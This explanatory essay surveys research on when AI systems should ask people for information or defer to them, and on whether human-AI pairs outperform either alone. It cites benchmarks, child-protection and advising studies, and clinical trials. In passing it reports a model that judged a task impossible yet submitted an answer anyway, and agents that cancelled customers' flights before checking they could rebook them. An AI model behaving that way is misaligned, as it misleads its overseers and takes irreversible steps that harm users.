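If the AI always asks for permission, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. On the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On the new one it is worth +2, so she agrees. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by running code for the old system without asking, since little can go wrong, and asking only about code for the new one. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking her.

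Asking her which system she has is better than both policies, because the AI could then run the code only when the code matches her system, for an average of 2. Here, asking for a fact is better than asking for approval, which illustrates the argument for the context role.

It would work equally well if the AI told her which code it had and left the decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide alone without any loss. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer letting the AI decide. In practice, the choice depends largely on whose knowledge is easier to pass on. A patient can name a drug in one message, but a doctor may struggle to explain why someone she has known for years seems unwell.

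Garber and colleagues show that when information is only partly shared, giving the person more of it sometimes makes it optimal for the AI to defer to her less often.

### Do people add anything in practice?

Some early evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the county began showing hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for the families reported to them, and the workers decided which families to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, which let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova check whether workers followed them anyway (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

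Workers often noticed when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher, and in around 30% of the rest. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The workers had heard the callers' allegations, which the tool had not used. But they could also look up the county records that the tool had misread, so part of what they added was data the tool would have had if it had worked correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

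A randomised trial in another county gives stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection. For a random selection of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score based only on past records. The agency had deliberately excluded the current allegation from the score, so the social workers always had information that the tool lacked.

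Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The teams investigated the same share of families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, but they chose differently. They mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared the teams some of the work of reconstructing a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what was new.

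Teams sometimes decided not to investigate even when a child had the highest possible score. When teams could see the score, the children they left out went on to suffer only slightly more harm than average, compared with much more when teams couldn't see it. This suggests that the workers could tell which high scores needed no action. A rule to investigate every top score would not have allowed for these exceptions.

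The evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm overall is less certain. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the trial had no group in which it did. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score still did better than the algorithm, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

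College advisers can learn more than hotline workers because they meet the same students repeatedly. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded on a checklist which of 20 kinds of action they had taken, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling.

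The researchers paired students who looked almost identical in the university's data, then randomly swapped their advisers' recorded actions. If those actions reflected only the data and had no effect, swapping them should not change how well they predicted the students' results. Swapping did change this for five kinds of action, which made up 67% of everything the advisers did.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone can never establish that context improved 67% of the advice. A student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably already plans to return, so the advice would predict returning even if it were useless. The comparison also relied on information from when students enrolled, so a poor second-year grade would count as hidden context even though software could easily read it.

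The advisers' notes show some of what they knew. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another was at college mainly because their father had pressured them, and the adviser wanted to find courses that would inspire them.

Context also takes time to collect. Of the eleven universities in the wider trial, only Georgia State had significant gains. Schechtman and colleagues think staffing was part of the reason. Georgia State had about 150 students per adviser in the trial, a ratio that many other universities could not maintain.

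### Can the context be digitised?

If an AI could collect all this information itself, it would need people less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect this to happen in much of the economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the person on the spot should decide, because central planners could never gather the local knowledge that good decisions require. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can turn much of that knowledge into data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew customers' tastes better than distant executives did, but Walmart's head office can now work out those tastes from sales records.

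One model compares control by a head office with control by two local managers. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, the business does better when they control their own shops. Once that knowledge can be transferred, the benefits of coordination may outweigh the benefits of independence. For example, if a manager's effort is worth a fifth as much without the head office as with it, central control is better when coordinating the shops multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6.

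This argument is persuasive for plain facts. A clinic could obtain pharmacy records, or have its system ask every patient monthly about new medicines. Garber and colleagues' result then applies, and an AI that has everything the doctor knows gains nothing by deferring to her.

Other context is harder to collect. Advisers at Georgia State gave many different reasons for the same action, so adding a few fields to a database would not capture them. Schechtman and colleagues accept that language models could gather some of this from students, but think people may reveal sensitive matters only to someone they have a relationship with. Collecting more data also raises privacy concerns. When circumstances have changed recently, someone may have to notice the new pattern before there are enough examples for a system to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge many of these limits, including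 rare cases, unusual preferences and privacy law, but expect people to keep an advantage only in increasingly rare cases as AI improves.

An organisation may also choose to keep some information from its AI. The agency in Grimon and Mills's trial withheld the current allegation from its tool, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. Grimon and Mills think this may have helped the workers and the tool work well together, although an algorithm with richer data might have made better predictions.

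Digitising context could even reduce its supply. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people who study their own situation also add to what everyone knows. If AI agents remove the reason to learn, that shared knowledge may gradually disappear. For instance, an adviser who stops meeting students will no longer discover the problems that future records should include.

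More data helps least with trade-offs. A child-protection agency might learn from it how many injuries it would prevent by investigating 40% of reported families instead of 30%, and how many blameless families it would visit. Data can't determine how many of those visits are justified to prevent one injury. An AI might accurately predict what the agency's director would choose. That would be enough in the off-switch game, where the person's values are just another unknown for the robot to estimate. But a public agency needs someone with the authority to make that choice and to change it later. Similarly, a system may correctly predict that the man with the sore knee would accept the risk to his kidneys, but he still hasn't agreed to it.

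## Do AI systems ask for what they do not know, and do people tell them?

AI systems often fail to ask for information they need, although the newest models do much better than those of early 2026. People also often leave out the fact that matters. The context role depends on both the question and the answer. In the renewal case, the system has to ask about other medicines, and the patient has to mention the ibuprofen. Researchers have tested systems' questions more thoroughly than people's answers, usually with software in place of the person.

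### Asking when instructions have gaps

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or muddled some of the information each one needed. Most tasks had three to five gaps. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another asked for statistics about northern California schools but named southern ones. Human reviewers checked that an agent could not guess the missing details or look them up.

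The agent could question a simulated person, which was a language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question was about one of the gaps, the agent received the answer. Otherwise it received the reply "irrelevant question".

Many gaps became visible only after work began. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. A manager who invites questions only at the start would therefore hear about few gaps.

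Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Let *P* be the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap (precision), and *R* the share of gaps that it resolves by asking (recall). Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which resolve one gap each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore about 15%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asks one good question on the same task and guesses the rest has perfect precision but 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

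In April 2026, models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask for it. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only one or two questions per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked nearly seven per database task, but barely a third of them were about missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

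The drop is steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an even chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 6% of attempts. This requirement is harsh, but a single missing fact can also make a prescription go wrong.

Models may stop asking too soon because they underestimate how much information is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic problems that lacked two necessary facts. The models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. In problems based on clinical guidelines, asking in the wrong order made the final answers less accurate, even when a model got all the information it needed.

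### Training and newer models

Developers can train a model to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward equal to the share of gaps the model found. Even without that final reward, a question raised the model's expected reward if it had more than a one-in-four chance of targeting a gap.

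*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised the model's Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks, and that the model also solved more of both. Training on either type of task alone improved its questions on the other. This suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask, although the researchers tested it on only 30 new tasks of each type.

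Newer models have closed much of the gap. On Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77% as of December 2026. The test conditions have probably changed somewhat since the April paper, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% there and 38% on this ranking, but the best models still score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same ranking.

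The ranking may place newer models too high, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and developers could have trained on them. The score also appears to count solved tasks, so it doesn't measure how many needless questions a model asked.

### When the records look complete

A record that looks complete but is out of date is harder to notice than a missing definition of "quick". *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a simulation, knows what has changed that day.

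In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two drivers. The records say the first driver must return to the depot by 11:40, but the operator knows that today the deadline is 10:00. An agent that doesn't ask may assign a route that is too long. The operator also knows that the second driver must be back by 10:40. This sounds just as important, but it doesn't change which plan is best. Tang and colleagues call such a look-alike fact a twin, and use twins to check whether an agent asks about what matters or asks about everything.

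They measure how much a fact matters by its regret. Each plan has a loss, ℓ, which is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan is worse than the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a hidden fact *h* is

Δ(*h*) = min over plans *x* of max{ℓ(*x*, if *h* is false), ℓ(*x*, if *h* is true)}

Each plan has two possible losses, and the chosen plan is the one whose larger loss is smallest. That loss is the result of having to plan without knowing *h*.

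Suppose the best plan covers 100 km if the first driver has until 11:40, and 110 km if the deadline is 10:00. The shorter plan fails completely if the deadline is 10:00, for a loss of 1. The longer plan works either way and is at worst 10% longer than necessary, so the regret is 0.1. The second driver's deadline has a regret of 0 because one plan is best in both cases.

Not knowing a fact can cause no regret even when the fact has a large effect on profit. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about the price would not have saved any money.

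Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. The 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows every other hidden fact. A 25-minute limit on rides has no regret by itself, but a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent therefore can't rank its questions reliably by considering each one separately. Regret doesn't account for how likely a fact is, so a real dispatcher would also need to weigh that, as in the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking.

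The four tested models' first plans were impossible to carry out 5–28% of the time when the models were given every fact, and 58–98% of the time when they had to ask for missing facts. The table shows these results beside the same models' scores on HiL-Bench.

| Model | HiL-Bench score | Questions per Ask2Decide task | Impossible first plans | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
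| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62% | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61% | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56% | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The other three models learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins, so their questions only slightly favored what mattered. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks with proven best plans, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

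An agent that scores well on HiL-Bench evidently won't always ask good questions in Ask2Decide. The two tests use different software and instructions, which may explain part of the difference. But a more important reason is probably that an agent in HiL-Bench discovers that information is missing as it works, whereas the records in Ask2Decide already contain a return time, which happens to be wrong today. The ibuprofen case is more like Ask2Decide, because the patient's record lists his medicines and nothing in it suggests that the list is incomplete.

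The agents could revise a rejected plan twice, but 42–58% of their plans were still impossible after that. GLM-5.3 Flash's share of impossible plans fell from 98% to 58% even though it asked almost no questions, because a rejection is a sign that something has changed. This helps in an office where somebody checks the plan before anyone acts on it, but the first sign of a bad prescription may be that the patient falls ill.

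Agents sometimes discover a problem only after they have acted. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best of 17 models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before discovering that they could not make the new booking. An agent should resolve any uncertainty before it takes a step it can't undo.

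### Do people give the missing fact?

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks. The participants could see the hidden facts and whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. When a language model played the operator without imitating human habits, the figure was 7%.

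The participants' instructions may have encouraged this. They were told to answer only questions about a specific object, such as a particular vehicle, so some may have thought they shouldn't volunteer anything. But the language model had the same rule and still gave the fact far more often.

Real operators might be more or less forthcoming than the participants were. A dispatcher whose driver is going to be late has more reason to explain the problem than a volunteer in an experiment. But the participants could read the relevant fact from a note, while a dispatcher would have to remember it and realise that the agent didn't know it.

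The missing facts had little effect on the final plans. When people answered the agent's questions, 8% of the final plans were impossible, compared with 6% when the ordinary language model answered. The agent could ask again and submit up to three plans, so a curt reply often led to another exchange rather than a failure.

The results in the table come from a simulated operator that withholds the correcting fact about as often as the 19 participants did, so they depend on those people's habits. They also come from a single run of each task. Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, the plausible range for relevant facts learned (42–63%) overlaps with the range for twins (30–53%). The increase in impossible plans is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the exact percentages could be quite different with other people.

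Simulated people are also unrealistically reliable. The simulated person in HiL-Bench has a correct answer for every piece of missing information, while a real person may misremember, misunderstand the question or give the answer that suits them. A patient embarrassed about his drinking, for example, may understate it.

In another respect, the tests are harder than real life. In both, an agent gains little from asking a broad question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" Ask2Decide forbids the operator to answer it, because the agent could then obtain every fact at once, and HiL-Bench treats such questions as irrelevant. These rules make sense for measuring whether an agent can work out what it needs to know. But in a clinic the question is quick and sensible, and a patient might well respond by mentioning his knee.

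### When to interrupt someone

When an AI agent asks a question, a person has to spend time answering it. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) note in *LHAW* that the question can also interrupt the agent's work, cause delays and make the person switch between tasks.

Designers therefore need a policy for when an AI system should ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes the problem as learning when an agent should act alone and when it should ask an expert. A simple policy is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below some level, but this works only if the agent is less confident on the tasks it will fail.

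According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, recent models have become better at matching their average confidence to their average accuracy, but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they will fail. For example, if an agent solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one, its confidence is accurate on average but does not show which tasks need a person.

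Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on whether other agents are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on that detail. The person is only sometimes free and answers one question at a time.

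In their running example, an agent choosing a supplier doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single search of earlier orders would find the answer, and that the manager is free half the time. Given the costs they assume, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask the manager only if that fails, so the manager answers in 50% of cases.

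If the agent still has prices to calculate, it should ask immediately and calculate them while the manager answers. If she is busy, it should search for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. The manager now answers in 75% of cases, even though this is the most efficient policy overall. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time. This agent would also score lower on Ask-F1, which treats a question as irrelevant if the agent could have found the answer itself.

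The best order for answering questions can change when another task arrives. Suppose a person has questions from two tasks. Task A is urgent, with a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B is less urgent, with a 10% chance. She should answer A first. If task C then arrives, which is even less urgent but which only she can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search the records. That search will probably succeed and leave her free for C.

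Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that counts the delay each question causes to the others when deciding whether to ask it. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tried it with language-model agents that chose suppliers. When searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11% compared with a policy that ignored the queue if the person answering questions was free a quarter of the time, and nothing if she was always free. Each figure comes from ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

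The model assumes that her answers are always correct and that an agent always knows whether its search has succeeded. Searches are less dependable in practice. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes a test with ambiguous research questions in which agents that kept searching often did worse than agents that guessed.

### The expert as a tool

An agent can consult an expert much as it would use a search engine. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) built a system that does this for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. An agent might lack a fact, such as the need for a pickaxe to mine stone, or it might wander the surface when an experienced player would dig down.

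The agent first tries to solve the problem alone. If it fails at a step more than three times in a row, a second model questions the expert and follows up on unclear answers. The second model then writes a new plan, which the agent carries out. Wang, He and Lu trained this second model on general knowledge questions, so it learned to use a source of information without learning the game.

Ten people with Minecraft experience each served as the expert for 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with the full system. In a simpler version, the expert read the agent's log and gave advice, which the agent used directly. This version succeeded 68% of the time and took 310 seconds of the expert's time per task, compared with 79 seconds for the full system. The questioning model thus saved the expert time and made better use of the advice.

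Waiting for repeated failures is reasonable in a game, where a failed attempt does little harm and the agent can detect it. Even in the game, though, the agent's success at making a stone pickaxe dropped sharply when the researchers let it fail more than three times before asking. The ramipril renewal would give no sign of failure, because the pharmacy would dispense the drug and the system would record a success.

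The Minecraft expert is in the context role, because a player with different knowledge might have led the agent to a different plan. Advice such as "dig down" even draws on some judgement about strategy. But she isn't a partner, because the model chooses the questions and writes the final plan. She also has no rule to appeal to if she thinks the plan is wrong.

A professional who answers an AI system's questions could easily end up being used more like an instrument. To save time, designers might limit her to yes-or-no questions, and then to questions that any competent person would answer the same way. If the system asks a doctor only whether the last kidney test was normal, she is just reading out a record, and her knowledge of the patient makes no difference. A simulated person who can only look up answers is convenient for testing an agent, but is a poor model for the professional's job.

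People in the context role need a chance to mention things that the system did not ask about. The doctor who noticed her patient limping could not have reported it to a system that asked only about his kidney test. An open question at the end would give her that chance, and showing her the proposed prescription would let her check whether the system had interpreted her answer correctly. Without either, she could answer every question truthfully and still contribute to a harmful decision, so it is hard to say how far a professional's duty to supply accurate context should extend.

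## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

People tend to decide better with an AI's help than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. This matters for the partner role, which takes more of a professional's time than answering a system's questions. A clinic that pays a doctor to discuss prescriptions with an AI will hope for complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either would alone. If the AI would have done better without the doctor, involving her makes the prescriptions worse.

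### Why a second opinion can make things worse

Suppose an AI and a doctor each estimate how many days a patient will spend in hospital. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the AI is typically wrong by about one day and the doctor by about two. Their error variances, which are the averages of their squared errors, are 1 and 4. The hospital combines the two estimates, giving weight *w* to the AI and 1 − *w* to the doctor. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has an error variance of

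*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 4

The variance is smallest when *w*, the AI's weight, is 0.8, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The pair beats the AI alone, even though the doctor is much less accurate, because some of their errors cancel out. With equal weights, the variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the hospital would do better to use the AI alone. Including the doctor's estimate improves on the AI only if her weight is below 0.4.

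Errors are rarely independent, because the doctor and the AI often rely on the same notes. If the notes don't mention that the patient lives alone on the fourth floor, both will probably guess too few days. A correlation of *r* between their errors adds 4*r* × *w*(1 − *w*) to the variance, with these results:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the doctor | Variance at the best weight | Variance if her weight is 0.2 | Variance if her weight is 0.5 |
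|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

The AI alone has a variance of 1 in every row. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the doctor's estimate is zero, so averaging it in makes the result less accurate. Her estimate helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the AI's typical error to hers, which is one half here. If a new version of the AI is typically wrong by only half a day, that limit drops to a quarter.

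Someone who treats correlated errors as independent will give the weaker estimate too much weight. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A physician might treat a worrying blood test and an AI's warning as two separate pieces of evidence when the warning is largely based on the same test. In their model, an AI's advice helps if its new information is worth more than the harm the person does by misusing the advice.

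The outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- **Little overlap.** Even someone who neglects correlation benefits from the advice. The pair does best until the AI becomes good enough to decide alone.
- **Moderate overlap.** A weak AI makes the person worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until the AI improves.
- **High overlap.** The pair is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is better, and then the AI should.

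The hospital example shows how a weak AI can do harm. If the doctor's variance is 1, the AI's is 4 and the correlation is 0.5, a doctor who gives the AI a weight of 0.2 raises her variance from 1 to 1.12. Amin and colleagues find that in all three cases the AI eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

A doctor may also not know how accurate an AI is on her kind of case. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can still be sure of benefiting from it. In their basic model, she needs

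*γ* < *δ* × *n*

where *γ* is the most that her errors and the AI's could vary together, *δ* is the least that the AI's predictions could vary with the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in her own judgements that is error. If *δ* is 0.5, a novice whose *n* is 0.6 is safe as long as *γ* is below 0.3. For an expert whose *n* is 0.1, the limit is 0.05. If their errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, both can find a safe way to use the AI.

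This is a lower standard than complementarity, because it only requires the doctor to do better than she would alone. It may still be hard to meet. When Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions in forecasting and social science, the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that other people might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

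An organisation can check in advance whether either the person or the AI has anything to add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on past cases. It compares how well an ideal reasoner could do knowing only the doctors' decisions with how well it could do knowing the AI's predictions too. The difference is the most the AI could add. In an online experiment, people improved more when they worked with an AI that had more to add by this measure.

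The same calculation in reverse shows what doctors could add to the AI, but averaging may not be the best way to use their knowledge. If the doctor knows about the fourth-floor flat, she should tell the system so that it can revise its estimate.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples.

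Pairs of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). The second comparison is demanding because an organisation would have to know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also makes the standard slightly too high.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks found both patterns:

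| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people looking at hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. If this is right, then as AI overtakes people at more tasks, it becomes harder for the two together to do better than either alone.

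The type of task also mattered. Pairs scored 0.27 below the better party on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

A likely reason is that creating something divides more naturally into parts than deciding does. A person can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine passages. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

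A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which was rare in the earlier experiments. It used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI pairs did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The uncertainty ranges for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so the result doesn't show that pairs have become worse. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes by the agents.

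The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the earlier explanation, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% cannot show complementarity, however large the improvement they report. Some medical researchers think it is right to leave out the AI-only test. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, an article on research design, argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, because regulations require human oversight.

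That is a reasonable test for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system for its doctors. But regulators need to know how the AI performs alone, because otherwise they can't tell how much the requirement harms or helps patients.

### Trials with doctors

The trial that made this problem widely known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, which is now long out of date. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The two groups scored about the same, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to write good prompts, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any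 explanation for these results.

Later trials gave doctors more help with using the AI:

- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors work with a version of GPT-4 that formed its own opinion, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own first.
- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an AI followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.
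- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, difficult written cases. One group could revise its answers after seeing suggestions from GPT-5.
- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, showed 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, some a list of five possible diagnoses, and some a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

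The trials scored answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62% | 75% | No clear difference from doctors with AI |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |
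| Spitzer and colleagues | Baseline | 12 points above baseline (with reasoning) | Better than every group of doctors |

All four later trials found that AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the five trials. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI came close to matching the AI alone, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. (The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, but the results section gives 87%.) The trial's figure for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of the group that then consulted the AI, rather than from a separate group.

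Much of the AI's advantage in the nephrology trial was lost because doctors often did not follow its correct advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Doctors rarely followed bad advice. When they were right at first and saw an incorrect suggestion, they switched to a wrong answer in only 1 of 69 cases. This pattern is the reverse of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice.

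According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard tested 227 radiologists with an AI that was better than 78% of them at reading chest X-rays. Seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

Showing the AI's reasoning may help doctors decide when to trust it. In a trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, while those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong top suggestion at least 63% of the time. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could explain part of the benefit. The trial's three formats made no significant difference in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all of them, although there were fewer of these cases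 to compare.

In the simulated consultations, the AI helped most with hard cases. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they could see its answer and 40% if they could not, but this difference could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with the tool's maker, Medsys AI, and the doctors without AI were not allowed to look anything up, so the benefit might be smaller in normal practice.

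### Did the doctors know anything the AI didn't?

In all five trials, the doctor and the AI worked from essentially the same information. In Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, the cases were summaries that clinicians had already prepared, so doctors could not observe the patient for signs such as a limp. The simulated consultations differed slightly because the doctor chose the questions and the AI only processed the conversation, so the AI's score "alone" depended partly on how well the doctor interviewed the patient.

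These trials tested whether doctors reason differently enough from an AI to correct it, but not whether they can add knowledge of the patient that the AI lacks. Doctors and an AI working from the same information tend to make the same errors, so it is especially hard for them to do better together than either would alone.

Doctors had more to contribute in the cardiology trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google, and one without. The cardiologists could see the heart scans and other raw test data, but AMIE had only the written reports.

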